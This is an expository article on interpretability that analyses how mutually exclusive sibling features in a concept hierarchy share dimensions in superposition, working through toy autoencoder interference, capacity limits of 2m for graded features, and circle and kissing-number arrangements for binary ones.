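# Mutually exclusive features in superposition: how siblings in a concept hierarchy share dimensions

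## Features, superposition and sibling concepts

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activation vector. A layer in an image classifier might need to record whether the dog in a photograph is a beagle, a husky or a poodle. It could use three numbers, one per breed, with 1 for the dog's breed and 0 for the others. But two numbers are enough, because the dog is exactly one of these breeds. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a plane at 120 degrees to one another, can represent the breeds. The layer then outputs the two coordinates of the tip of the arrow for the breed in the picture. The tips are far enough apart for a later layer to distinguish them easily.

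The saving depends on the breeds being mutually exclusive. If the layer had to record arbitrary combinations, the same arrows would fail because all three add up to zero, which is also the output for a picture with no dog.

In interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network stand for, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the theory concerns features that are rare and unrelated to one another. Real concepts are usually related, and many belong to hierarchies in which a thing that falls under one category cannot also fall under a sibling category.

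### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a beagle" or "is in French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not insist on it.

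How a network stores a feature is easier to pin down. Suppose a layer has m dimensions, meaning that its activation vector h is a list of m numbers, and that it represents d features. Each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction wᵢ, which is itself a list of m numbers. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

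h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

The linear representation hypothesis holds that trained networks approximately work this way. Earlier formal versions dealt with pairs of opposites such as male and female. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. Concept hierarchies are made up of concepts like these. The hypothesis has exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites quantities that language models store along curves and concepts that each take up several dimensions.

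The dot product measures how far two directions overlap. To compute wᵢ·wⱼ, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For directions of length 1 the answer is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The simplest way to read feature i from the layer is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which gives

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The term |wᵢ|² fᵢ is the signal. The rest is interference, the error that other features cause in the reading of feature i because their directions overlap with its own. A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some overlap is unavoidable once d exceeds m. How much error this overlap causes depends on the data, because a feature with value zero contributes nothing to the sum. A sparse feature is zero on most inputs, so it usually causes no interference.

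### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reproduce it. Theirs computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of the d feature values (the fᵢ above), and W is an m-by-d table of numbers whose columns are the directions wᵢ, so Wx is the activation vector h. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives the dot product of h with each direction. The bias b adds an adjustable constant to each of the d results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, x′, is the network's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between x and x′ small, with more weight on features the experimenter has marked as important. In the basic version of the data, each feature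 is zero with some fixed probability, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Everything after h is the readout, or decoder, which recovers feature values from the activation vector. This decoder is tied because it reuses the feature directions, whereas an untied decoder has its own.

The directions for the three breeds have length 1 and pairwise dot product −1/2. When the picture shows only a beagle, x is (1, 0, 0), and the hidden vector's dot products with the three directions are (1, −1/2, −1/2). With zero bias, ReLU removes the two negative entries, so the reconstruction is exact. Positive interference is more harmful because ReLU lets it through. A negative bias can cancel it but also reduces the true signal. If a beagle and a husky were both present at full strength, the dot products would be (1/2, 1/2, −1), and the autoencoder would reconstruct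 each of them at half its value.

### What "capacity" means

The number of features that m dimensions can hold is defined only for a given decoder, required accuracy and distribution of features. Capacity is the number of features that the decoder can recover from the m dimensions under those conditions.

A small example from Shi and colleagues shows why all three conditions are needed. Two features are stored in one dimension as an antipodal pair, meaning in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. The decoder errs only when both features are active, because h is then zero and both look absent. Shi and colleagues measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, and find that it equals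 1 − p/(1−p), or 0.89 at p = 0.1. The best linear decoder, which can only rescale h and add a constant, achieves an R² of 1/2 however rare the features are.

At p = 0.1, the single dimension can hold two features if the decoder has a ReLU and a 20% loss of variance is acceptable. It cannot if only a 5% loss is acceptable, and with a linear decoder it fails at both thresholds. With the same directions and the same p, making the two features mutually exclusive eliminates the ReLU decoder's errors but barely helps the linear decoder. In that case h has mean zero and variance 2p, and its covariance with f₁ is p, so the best linear R² is p²/(2p · p(1−p)) = 1/(2(1−p)), which is 0.56 at p = 0.1.

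Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities in discussions of capacity. One of them is purely geometric and answers a narrower question, namely what share of a dimension each feature has to itself. The fractional dimension of feature i is

|wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. In an antipodal pair of unit length each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the triangle of breeds each scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and three features at 2/3 use up exactly the two dimensions of the plane. The triangle is a case of the simplex, n equally spaced directions in n−1 dimensions, where all dot products between different directions equal −1/(n−1) and every feature scores (n−1)/n. Whatever the arrangement, the scores can never add up to more than m.

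The formula for fractional dimension contains no probabilities, so an antipodal pair scores 1/2 per feature whether its members are never active together or always are. When they are active together with equal strength, they cancel and the layer loses both. Fractional dimension therefore describes well where a network has put its features, but it doesn't by itself show whether they can be read.

### Sibling groups and exclusivity

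A sibling group is the set of concepts directly under one parent in a hierarchy, such as the breeds under "dog". Features are mutually exclusive if they are never active on the same input. They are anticorrelated if they are active together less often than they would be if they were independent, so exclusivity is the extreme case of anticorrelation. Usage varies, however. Elhage and colleagues use the term "anticorrelated feature sets" for sets in which only one feature can be active at a time, so the features in each set are mutually exclusive. Their toy networks tend to place these features in opposite directions.

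Exclusivity reduces the number of situations a layer must tell apart. *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2015), which builds such constraints into image classifiers, notes that n labels allow 2ⁿ combinations in general but only n + 1 if they all exclude one another, since either one label holds or none does. If one label must hold, n combinations remain. The difference between "at most one" and "exactly one" affects how exclusivity shows up in data, as the next calculation shows. The paper also allows soft exclusion, which makes a pair of labels unlikely to occur together instead of forbidding it.

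Language has mutually exclusive groups much larger than the dog breeds. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, give the example of the previous token, a token being the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit. If the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token in the vocabulary. Likewise, if two digits sum to 5, they cannot sum to any other number. Huang and Hahn suggest that exclusivity may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. The dog breeds give this some support, since three breeds that each appear in a third of all dog pictures are not sparse among those pictures, yet they share a plane without error. Sparsity also makes independent features approximately exclusive. Two such features that are each active on one input in a thousand are active together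 on one in a million.

### Why correlations hide exclusivity

That last figure has an awkward consequence for anyone who looks for exclusive features in data. Let two exclusive features each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each has mean p and variance p(1−p). Their product is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − p² = −p², and their correlation is

−p² / (p(1−p)) = −p/(1−p)

If two mutually exclusive features are each active with probability p = 0.001, their correlation is about −0.001. A researcher who saw only that correlation would take the features to be independent, even though they are never active together.

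If exactly one of n equally likely siblings is active on every input, each is active with probability p = 1/n, and the correlation between any two is −1/(n−1), which is also the dot product between directions in a simplex. The correlation is −1 for two siblings and −1/2 for three, but only about −0.01 for a hundred. In the ordinary case, the group is active with probability q, so each sibling has p = q/n and the correlation is −q/(n−q). This is negligible if the group is either large or rarely active.

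Counting how often features are active together gives much stronger evidence of exclusivity for a whole group than for a single pair. Two independent features with p = 0.001 should be active together about once in a million inputs, but there is about a 37% chance that a sample of that size contains no such input. Among a hundred independent features of this rarity, two or more would be active together on some 4,600 of a million inputs, compared with none for a hundred exclusive siblings. Using this evidence requires already knowing which features belong together.

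### What a hierarchy combines

A hierarchy is not enough to identify the groups, because "hierarchy" can refer to several relations between concepts, which have different effects on how features can share space.

A child concept implies its parent. Every beagle is a dog, so the "beagle" feature is never active without the "dog" feature. Siblings may be mutually exclusive, in which case their features are never active together. Whole branches may also exclude each other. If nothing is both a dog and a cat, then every breed of dog excludes every breed of cat, so no beagle is a Siamese.

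A tree of concepts guarantees that a child implies its parent, but not that siblings exclude each other. Ding and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that files English nouns under more general ones. WordNet does not record exclusions, so they had to assume that any two labels exclude each other unless one falls under the other. If "puppy" and "husky" were both filed under "dog", that rule would treat them as mutually exclusive, even though a dog can be both. Whether siblings exclude each other also depends on what the features describe. A single animal cannot be both a dog and a cat, but a photograph can contain one of each, or two dogs of different breeds. Features for the identity of the previous token are always mutually exclusive, because each position has only one previous token.

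Making whole branches mutually exclusive greatly reduces the number of possible feature combinations. Suppose there are G = 10 sibling groups of n = 10 siblings each, so d = 100 features, ignoring the parents. Without constraints, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. If siblings exclude each other but the groups vary independently, the structure Huang and Hahn propose, each group has 11 possible states. This gives 11¹⁰ combinations, about 26 billion, with k = qG groups active at once on average. If the branches also exclude each other, only 101 combinations remain.

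But these totals overstate the benefit of exclusivity. Sparse independent features already avoid nearly all of the 10³⁰ combinations, because large numbers of them are almost never active together. To find how many more features fit into m dimensions because siblings exclude each other, we have to compare exclusive siblings with independent features that are active just as often, using the same decoder and error tolerance for both.

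## Why toy networks put features that never co-occur in opposite directions

When the directions of two features overlap, the network makes one kind of error on inputs where only one feature is active and another kind on inputs where both are. Mutually exclusive features are never active together, so the second kind of error never occurs for them.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, name the two kinds of error, following Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two overlapping features is active and the decoder must read the other as absent. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and the decoder must read the strength of each.

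Let A and B be features that each equal 0 or 1, and let their directions have length 1 and dot product c. The decoder reads A by taking the dot product of the activation vector with A's direction. There are four cases.

| Active features | Reading along A's direction | Correct value of A |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| B only | c | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 + c | 1 |

If c = 0.3, the decoder has to separate a reading of 0.3 from a reading of 1 to deal with alternating interference. A bias of −0.3 followed by a ReLU turns the lower reading into 0, and multiplying by 1/0.7 brings the higher one back to 1. A suitable threshold exists for any two different directions.

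The same decoder fails when both features are active. The reading is then 1.3, so the decoder outputs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, when it should output 1. A correct decoder would have to output 0 for low readings and 1 for both medium and high ones, but a ReLU's output keeps rising with its input above the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a response is much harder to produce with the nonlinear functions that language models use. A network can produce a flat-topped response by subtracting one ReLU from another, which is enough for a single pair but not when more features are active. If A is absent but four features that each overlap it by 0.3 are present, the reading is 1.2, higher than for A alone, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

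When only B is active, a negative overlap makes A's reading negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero however strong B is, with no bias needed. This matters for features with graded values, which Gurnee and colleagues expect to suffer more from interference than binary ones. With an overlap of +0.3, B at full strength produces the same reading as A at strength 0.3, so a threshold that removes one also removes the other. A negative overlap avoids this alternating interference, but when both features are active, each reduces the other's reading. This simultaneous interference is worst when the directions are opposite (c = −1), where equally strong features cancel.

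Alternating interference arises when exactly one of two features is active, and simultaneous interference arises when both are. If A and B are independent and each is active with probability p, these cases have probabilities 2p(1−p) and p². For p = 0.01, these are 0.0198 and 0.0001. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, since a rare feature is rarely needed. So as features become rarer, alternating interference shrinks only about as fast as the benefit, while simultaneous interference shrinks much faster. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the loss from simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition. Mutually exclusive features are never active together, so for them this loss is zero at every p.

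### Two features in one dimension

An antipodal pair stores two features in one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and h = f₁ − f₂. Its ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are active, with a squared error of 1 for each. If the features are binary and independently active with probability p, the total expected error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to f₁ and always reading f₂ as 0 has an expected error of p. Shi and colleagues point out that sharing therefore has the lower error only if 2p² < p, or p < 1/2.

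They add a caveat about the baseline. A decoder that has dropped f₂ does better to guess its average value, p, than to guess 0. The error is then p(1−p), and the break-even point falls to p = 1/3. But the pair can improve its guesses too. When h is 0, the decoder cannot tell "both" from "neither", and its best guess for each feature is the chance that both are present, which is p²/(p² + (1−p)²). The toy autoencoder can produce that guess with a positive bias and slightly shorter directions. The total error becomes

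2p²(1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²)

which is below p(1−p) for every p under 1/2. With the best guesses on both sides, the break-even point is back at one half.

The calculation used independence only to get the probability that both features are active. If r is that probability for any pair of features, the pair's error without the refined guesses is 2r. Sharing therefore beats dropping when r < p/2, which means that B is present on fewer than half of the inputs that contain A. For independent features that fraction is p, so they must be sparse to keep the error low. For exclusive features it is 0, so the error is zero at any density. In the extreme case, p = 1/2, exactly one of two exclusive features is active on every input, and they still share the dimension without error, while independent features of that density gain nothing by sharing.

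Exclusivity therefore matters little when features are sparse. At p = 0.01, an independent pair sharing a dimension has an error of 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for dropping one feature. Sharing already avoids 98% of the loss, so exclusivity can remove only the remaining 2%. At p = 0.3, the errors are 0.18 and 0.3, so exclusivity removes an error 60% as large as the loss from dropping a feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, with two independent features and one dimension. They varied how dense the features were and made the second from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. For each setting they trained ten networks and discarded the worst. The second feature ended up ignored, alone in the dimension, or opposite the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the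 expected loss exactly for networks without biases. He found that the two features can also share one direction, with both weights near 1/√2 and of the same sign, when the features are dense and both important.

Whether two features are better placed in opposite directions or the same direction depends on how often they co-occur. Suppose A and B are each active on a fraction p of inputs, and both are active on a fraction r. When active, they take independent random values between 0 and 1, as in the toy data. Opposite directions give an average error of 1/3 on inputs with both features and no error on the rest, for a total of r/3. In the same direction, each feature is read as the average of the two values. The average error is then 1/6 on inputs with one active feature and 1/12 on inputs with both, for a total of (p−r)/3 + r/12. The shared direction is better when r exceeds 4p/7, meaning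 that B is present on more than four sevenths of the inputs that contain A. Independent features can exceed this threshold if they are dense, but exclusive features have r = 0, the lowest possible value.

### The experiments on correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of related features. A correlated set imitates properties that tend to appear together, such as the fur, ears and eyes of an animal. A single random draw determines whether the whole set is zero. If not, each member takes its own random value between 0 and 1. An anticorrelated set is also zero with some fixed probability. Otherwise, one randomly chosen member takes a value between 0 and 1, and the others remain at zero.

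Most of these networks had only two hidden dimensions, so that the researchers could plot each feature's direction as a point in a plane. They trained several networks on each kind of data, then rotated and flipped the plots to make them comparable.

Two experiments each had four features, grouped into two pairs, in two dimensions. They differed only in which features were active together. The features in a pair lay in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated and at right angles when they were correlated.

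This arrangement no longer fits in the plane when there is a third correlated pair. In that experiment, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. The researchers note that six independent features would not form a hexagon. Neighbours in a hexagon have a dot product of +1/2, which would be harmful for most features. But when two features always appear together, their positive overlap at least raises each reading when it should be high.

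When the sets were active on at most about 5% of inputs, all six features kept their own directions. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged into a single direction, and between 15% and 20% a second pair did too. From 25% to 50%, all three pairs were merged. At higher densities, the network found the same solution as principal component analysis, a linear method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. For a merged pair a and b, the network keeps their scaled sum, (a+b)/√2, and loses their difference. The calculation for one dimension shows why merging is reasonable. For two features that are always active together, r = p, so merging gives a loss of p/12, while dropping one of them and reading it as 0 gives a loss of p/3.

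Two larger experiments fit the same pattern. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, features in the same set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between features from different sets. With two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, training often placed the six features at the vertices of an octahedron, which form three opposite pairs. Each pair had one feature from each set.

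Elhage and colleagues had a practical reason to care about which features share space. Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated features. If the groupings were random, researchers could detect these neurons by comparing networks, because only real features would recur. But co-occurrence affects which features share space, so networks trained on similar data may well group the same features, and the comparison would miss these neurons.

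### Why the opposites are siblings

The experiment with two exclusive pairs is small enough to solve. Call the sets {A₁, A₂} and {B₁, B₂}, and let each set be active with probability q, independently of the other. The four features can be arranged in a plane as two opposite pairs on perpendicular axes, and there are three ways to pair them. One puts each feature opposite its sibling, and the other two put each A opposite a B.

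If siblings are opposite, the decoder makes no error, because siblings are never active together. If instead A₁ is opposite B₁ and A₂ is opposite B₂, both sets are active with probability q², and half of those times the active members are opposites. They then cancel, which erases two binary features and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected error is q². For correlated sets, whose members are always active together, the same calculation gives a lower error when opposites come from different sets.

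| Arrangement | Error with two exclusive pairs | Error with two correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites from the same set | 0 | 4q |
| Opposites from different sets | q² | 4q² |

At q = 0.1, the exclusive pairs have errors of 0 and 0.01, and the correlated pairs have errors of 0.4 and 0.04. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, every error is a sixth as large and their ranking stays the same.

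The entry q² is also the error for four independent features that are each active with probability q/2, the same probability as for the exclusive ones. Features in different sets are independent, so a network benefits from the exclusivity in its data only if it puts features from the same set in opposite directions.

Given two pairs of mutually exclusive features, the toy autoencoder can reconstruct every input without error only if it puts the two features in each pair in opposite directions.

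1. When feature i alone is active with value x, its reading |wᵢ|²x + bᵢ must equal x for every x between 0 and 1. So wᵢ has length 1 and the bias is zero.
2. On the same input the sibling must read as zero. With no bias, that requires the dot product between siblings to be zero or negative.
3. When one feature from each set is active, with values x and y, the reading of the first is x + (wᵢ·wⱼ)y. This equals x only if wᵢ·wⱼ = 0, so features from different sets are perpendicular.
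4. A plane has room for two perpendicular lines. Each set therefore occupies one line, and two directions of length 1 on a line whose dot product is not positive must be opposite.

Apart from rotations and reflections, the arrangement in the pictures is the only perfect one. The argument doesn't depend on q, so it holds for sets that are active on most inputs as well as for rare ones. It does rely on the ReLU. In a linear version of the network, an overlap of −1 adds as much loss as an overlap of +1, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. The argument also relies on features never being negative. If they could take either sign, A₁ at −1 and A₂ at +1 would produce the same activation vector.

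### What the pictures leave open

The experiment favoured this arrangement because two exclusive pairs need two dimensions, and the network had two. Siblings could be kept opposite without leaving out another feature, so the experiment didn't test the trade-off that would matter in a crowded layer.

Only two siblings can all be opposite to each other, because a third cannot be opposite to both of the others. For n directions of length 1, the squared length of their sum is n plus all the pairwise dot products, and it cannot be negative. The average dot product between different directions is therefore at least −1/(n−1). A simplex reaches this limit, but for a hundred siblings the limit is only about −0.01, so the directions are almost perpendicular. Searching a trained network for opposite directions would therefore reveal very little about large exclusive groups, even if the network had arranged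 them as well as it could.

Independent sparse features also form antipodal pairs over a wide range of densities, so an opposite pair doesn't prove that two features are exclusive. The experiment lets us predict which features will be paired when the data contain exclusive ones.

The data were artificial, built so that exclusive features never occurred together, and the decoder was the tied ReLU. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who repeated some of the paper's other experiments, reported that the boundaries between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry.

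*Toy Models of Superposition* presents its evidence on anticorrelated features only as pictures. It does not count how many mutually exclusive features a layer of a given width can hold, or compare that number with the number of independent features of the same density. It lists as an open question whether superposition can pack anticorrelated features more efficiently. The outside replications published with the paper do not answer that question. Sachan, McGrath, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI all reproduced the basic results, and between them they covered the sharp boundaries, the geometry of identical independent features and the sudden jumps during training. None of them lists the experiments on correlated and anticorrelated sets among the results they reproduced.

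### Theories of the toy geometry

Elhage and colleagues explain their shapes by sorting the loss according to the number of active features. When features are sparse and independent, most inputs contain no active feature or one, so those terms dominate. On an input where only feature i is active, at full strength, the interference with equally important features is

Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

With zero bias, positive dot products add their squares to this sum and negative ones add nothing. If all directions have length 1, minimising the sum over all features resembles the Thomson problem of finding how mutually repelling charges spread out over a sphere. This is why the toy networks produce triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

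When features are independent, the loss on inputs with one active feature approximates the full loss, and the approximation improves with sparsity. It is exact at any density for a single set of mutually exclusive features, because no input contains two active features. With several such sets, an input can have two or more active features, but each must come from a different set. The loss terms for these inputs push the sets into perpendicular subspaces.

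Another line of theory concerns when sharing dimensions is worthwhile at all. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) with a quadratic loss and independent features, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In this model, features of intermediate importance get a fraction of a dimension only if their average fourth power exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Otherwise each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A binary feature meets this condition if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs. The model thus gives one precise version of the rule that sharing requires sparsity, but it doesn't cover mutually exclusive features because it assumes that features are independent.

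In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give the most complete recent account of the shapes. They trained 3,200 toy autoencoders on 1,024 features of equal importance and density, with hidden layers of 16 to 512 dimensions. In nearly all of the autoencoders, the features' fractional dimensions added up to almost exactly m, the number of hidden dimensions, which is the maximum possible. They call this capacity saturation, and their theory assumes it.

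Ivanov and colleagues analyze the m-by-m matrix F = WWᵀ, which adds up the contributions of all the feature directions. An eigenvector of F is a direction that F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. They show that each feature's fractional dimension has an upper bound, and that these bounds always add up to the number of dimensions that W uses. If the fractional dimensions add up to the same total, each one must equal its bound, which happens only if every feature direction is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features fall into clusters that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within each cluster, the features are spread so evenly that F stretches every direction by the same factor. This factor is 2 for an antipodal pair and 3/2 for a triangle. A cluster with one more feature than it has dimensions must be a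 simplex.

This accounts for the shapes but not for which features share them. Reordering the features leaves F unchanged, which Ivanov and colleagues count as an advantage because the geometry should not depend on labels. For exclusive features, however, the error does depend on the labels. In the experiment with two exclusive pairs, the same four directions can be assigned so that siblings are opposite each other or so that features from different pairs are. In both cases, F stretches every direction in the plane by 2, each feature has a fractional dimension of 1/2, and the total is 2. Both arrangements therefore satisfy the theorem, but placing siblings opposite each other gives no error, while the other arrangement gives an error of q².

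Ivanov and colleagues derive how the overlaps between feature directions change during training. The rate of change depends on products of reconstruction errors and feature values, averaged over the data. Mutually exclusive features would change these averages, so co-occurrence can affect training. When siblings point in opposite directions, there are no reconstruction errors, so the averages are zero and training can stop there. However, the paper's stability result concerns evenly spread clusters of features with uniform density, and its main runs also use such features.

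The paper's introduction uses anticorrelated features as a motive for the work. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish sharing dimensions merely to save space, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can because they hardly ever occur together, from sharing that reflects a relation between concepts, as with the days of the week. They illustrate the second kind with a hand-drawn three-dimensional layout in which rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails lie in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. But a player shows only one of rock, paper and scissors at a time, and a coin lands only one way. Exclusivity alone would make this layout free of error, even if the network never used the fact that paper beats rock. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues produced the same shape, a triangle with a perpendicular pair, from unrelated features.

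## How many exclusive features fit when only one is active

In a single group of n siblings, at most one is active on any input, so simultaneous interference never occurs and the decoder only has to deal with alternating interference. It must read the active sibling at its true value and every other sibling as zero. m dimensions may hold only 2m siblings or any number of them, depending on the decoder and the values the features take. The unlimited counts assume that nothing disturbs the activation vector and that the computer stores every number exactly.

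### Graded values and the limit of 2m

Suppose the active sibling can have any strength x between 0 and 1, and the decoder is the tied ReLU. As with the two exclusive pairs, exact recovery requires directions of length 1, zero bias and no positive dot products between siblings. The number of siblings that fit in m dimensions is therefore the largest number of directions that can all be at least 90 degrees apart.

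When only one feature is active at a time, m dimensions can hold up to 2m features, provided no two feature directions have a positive dot product. One dimension has only two directions, which are opposite. In m dimensions, if v is one of the feature directions, each of the others is the sum of a part along v and a part perpendicular to v. The parts along v are either zero or point opposite v, so the dot product of any two of them is zero or positive. The dot product of the full directions is zero or negative, so the dot product of their perpendicular parts must be too. These perpendicular parts lie in m−1 dimensions, and only the direction opposite v has a perpendicular part of zero. Each extra dimension therefore adds at most two directions, v and its opposite.

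Pairs of opposite arrows on perpendicular axes reach this limit. Other error-free arrangements hold fewer siblings. In three dimensions, three opposite pairs hold six siblings, a triangle plus an opposite pair perpendicular to it holds five, and a tetrahedron holds four. The triangle of dog breeds also falls short of the limit, since a plane can hold a fourth breed if the arrows point both ways along two perpendicular axes.

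A network that tolerates some error can do better with more than 2m features. Chen, Lau and colleagues studied this case in a plane in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), with exactly one feature active on each input and its value spread evenly between 0 and 1. They derived a formula for the average error and looked for regular polygons at which training could come to rest. The square has directions of length 1 and a bias of 0, as the argument above requires. The pentagon has directions of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28, and the hexagon has directions of length 1.32 and a bias of −0.62.

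With these numbers, the hexagon outputs zero for a feature weaker than about 0.35. When a feature is at full strength, it outputs 1.13 for that feature and 0.25 for each of its two neighbours. Even so, the hexagon has the lowest loss of the three shapes when there are six features, at 0.048. A pentagon that outputs a small constant for the sixth feature has a loss of 0.062, and by the same formula, a square that does this for two features has a loss of 0.097. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although they think it may happen occasionally.

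### Binary values on a circle

If every sibling is either 0 or 1, the decoder has to be right at only one strength, so the network can use the bias to cut off positive overlaps. Place n siblings at equal intervals around a circle, with squared length R and the same bias b for each. The active sibling reads R + b, its two neighbours read R cos(2π/n) + b, and siblings further away read less. The first of these readings should be 1, so b = 1 − R. The neighbours' reading should be zero or negative, which requires

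R ≥ 1/(1 − cos(2π/n))

Every n has an R that satisfies this, so any number of binary siblings fits in a plane. The table shows the smallest such R for several values of n. The margin is a sibling's readout when it is present minus its highest readout when another sibling is present instead. The margin here is always 1, so the relative margin, which is the margin divided by the full signal R, is 1/R.

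| Siblings (n) | Squared length (R) | Bias | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 507 | −506 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 50,661 | −50,660 | 0.00002 |

For large n, R is close to n²/20, so doubling the number of siblings divides the relative margin by four.

In the plane, each reading and its bias define a straight line, and the ReLU outputs zero for every point on one side of it. A straight line can separate any point on a circle from the rest. Researchers knew this long before the work on superposition, from the encoder problem, in which a network must pass N inputs through a narrow layer and reproduce them as N outputs. Kruglyak (1990), in *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem*, showed that two hidden units are enough. Phatak, Choi and Koren (1993), in *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N*, constructed such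 networks for every N and proved that one hidden unit is not enough for more than two inputs. With one hidden unit, all the points lie on a line, where a threshold can separate only the points at the two ends.

The circle works only if the values are binary. The output for a sibling at strength x is Rx + 1 − R, which at the smallest possible R is zero when x = cos(2π/n). With 12 siblings, one that weakens to 0.87 appears absent. With 100, a drop of 0.2% is enough. If the strength always lies between some minimum a and 1, a threshold can still detect the active sibling as long as neighbouring directions are more than arccos(a) apart. For a = 0.9, 13 siblings fit in a plane. As a approaches zero, the required angle approaches 90 degrees and the limit falls back to 2m.

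### More dimensions at the same margin

Siblings become crowded on a circle, but adding dimensions can quickly make room for more. In the hexagon, each sibling's vector has squared length 2, the bias is −1, and the relative margin is one half. With the same length and bias in any number of dimensions, the active sibling's readout is 2 − 1 = 1. The readout of a sibling at angle θ to it is 2 cos θ − 1, which is zero or negative when θ is at least 60 degrees. The number of siblings that fit at this margin is therefore the largest number of directions with at least 60 degrees between any two.

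Mathematicians call this number the kissing number, because it is also the number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If two of the outer spheres touch each other, their centres and the centre of the central sphere form an equilateral triangle, so the directions to them are 60 degrees apart. The exact value is known only for 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 dimensions (Cohn and Li, 2024, *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*), and other dimensions have only bounds. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) gives a lower bound for 32 dimensions, and *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) lists earlier ones for 48 and 64.

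| Dimensions (m) | Graded siblings, tied ReLU (2m) | Binary siblings at 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 16 | 240 |
| 24 | 48 | 196,560 |
| 32 | 64 | at least 352,320 |
| 48 | 96 | at least 52,416,000 |
| 64 | 128 | at least 331,737,984 |

A counting argument shows that the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension m. If we add directions at least 60 degrees apart until no more will fit, every point on the sphere is within 60 degrees of one of them, since otherwise there would be room for another. The region within 60 degrees of one direction covers at most a fraction (√3/2)^m of the sphere, so there must be at least (2/√3)^m directions. This bound is very loose in 24 dimensions, where it gives only 32, but it reaches 1.8 million in 100 dimensions and more than 10³¹ in 500.

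Sixty degrees is only one choice of angle. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) defines the general case, a spherical ψ-code, as a set of points on a sphere with an angle of at least ψ between any two. Siblings placed at such points need a squared length of 1/(1 − cos ψ) and have a relative margin of 1 − cos ψ. For a fixed number of siblings, the network should make ψ as large as possible, which is the Tammes problem, posed by a biologist in 1930.

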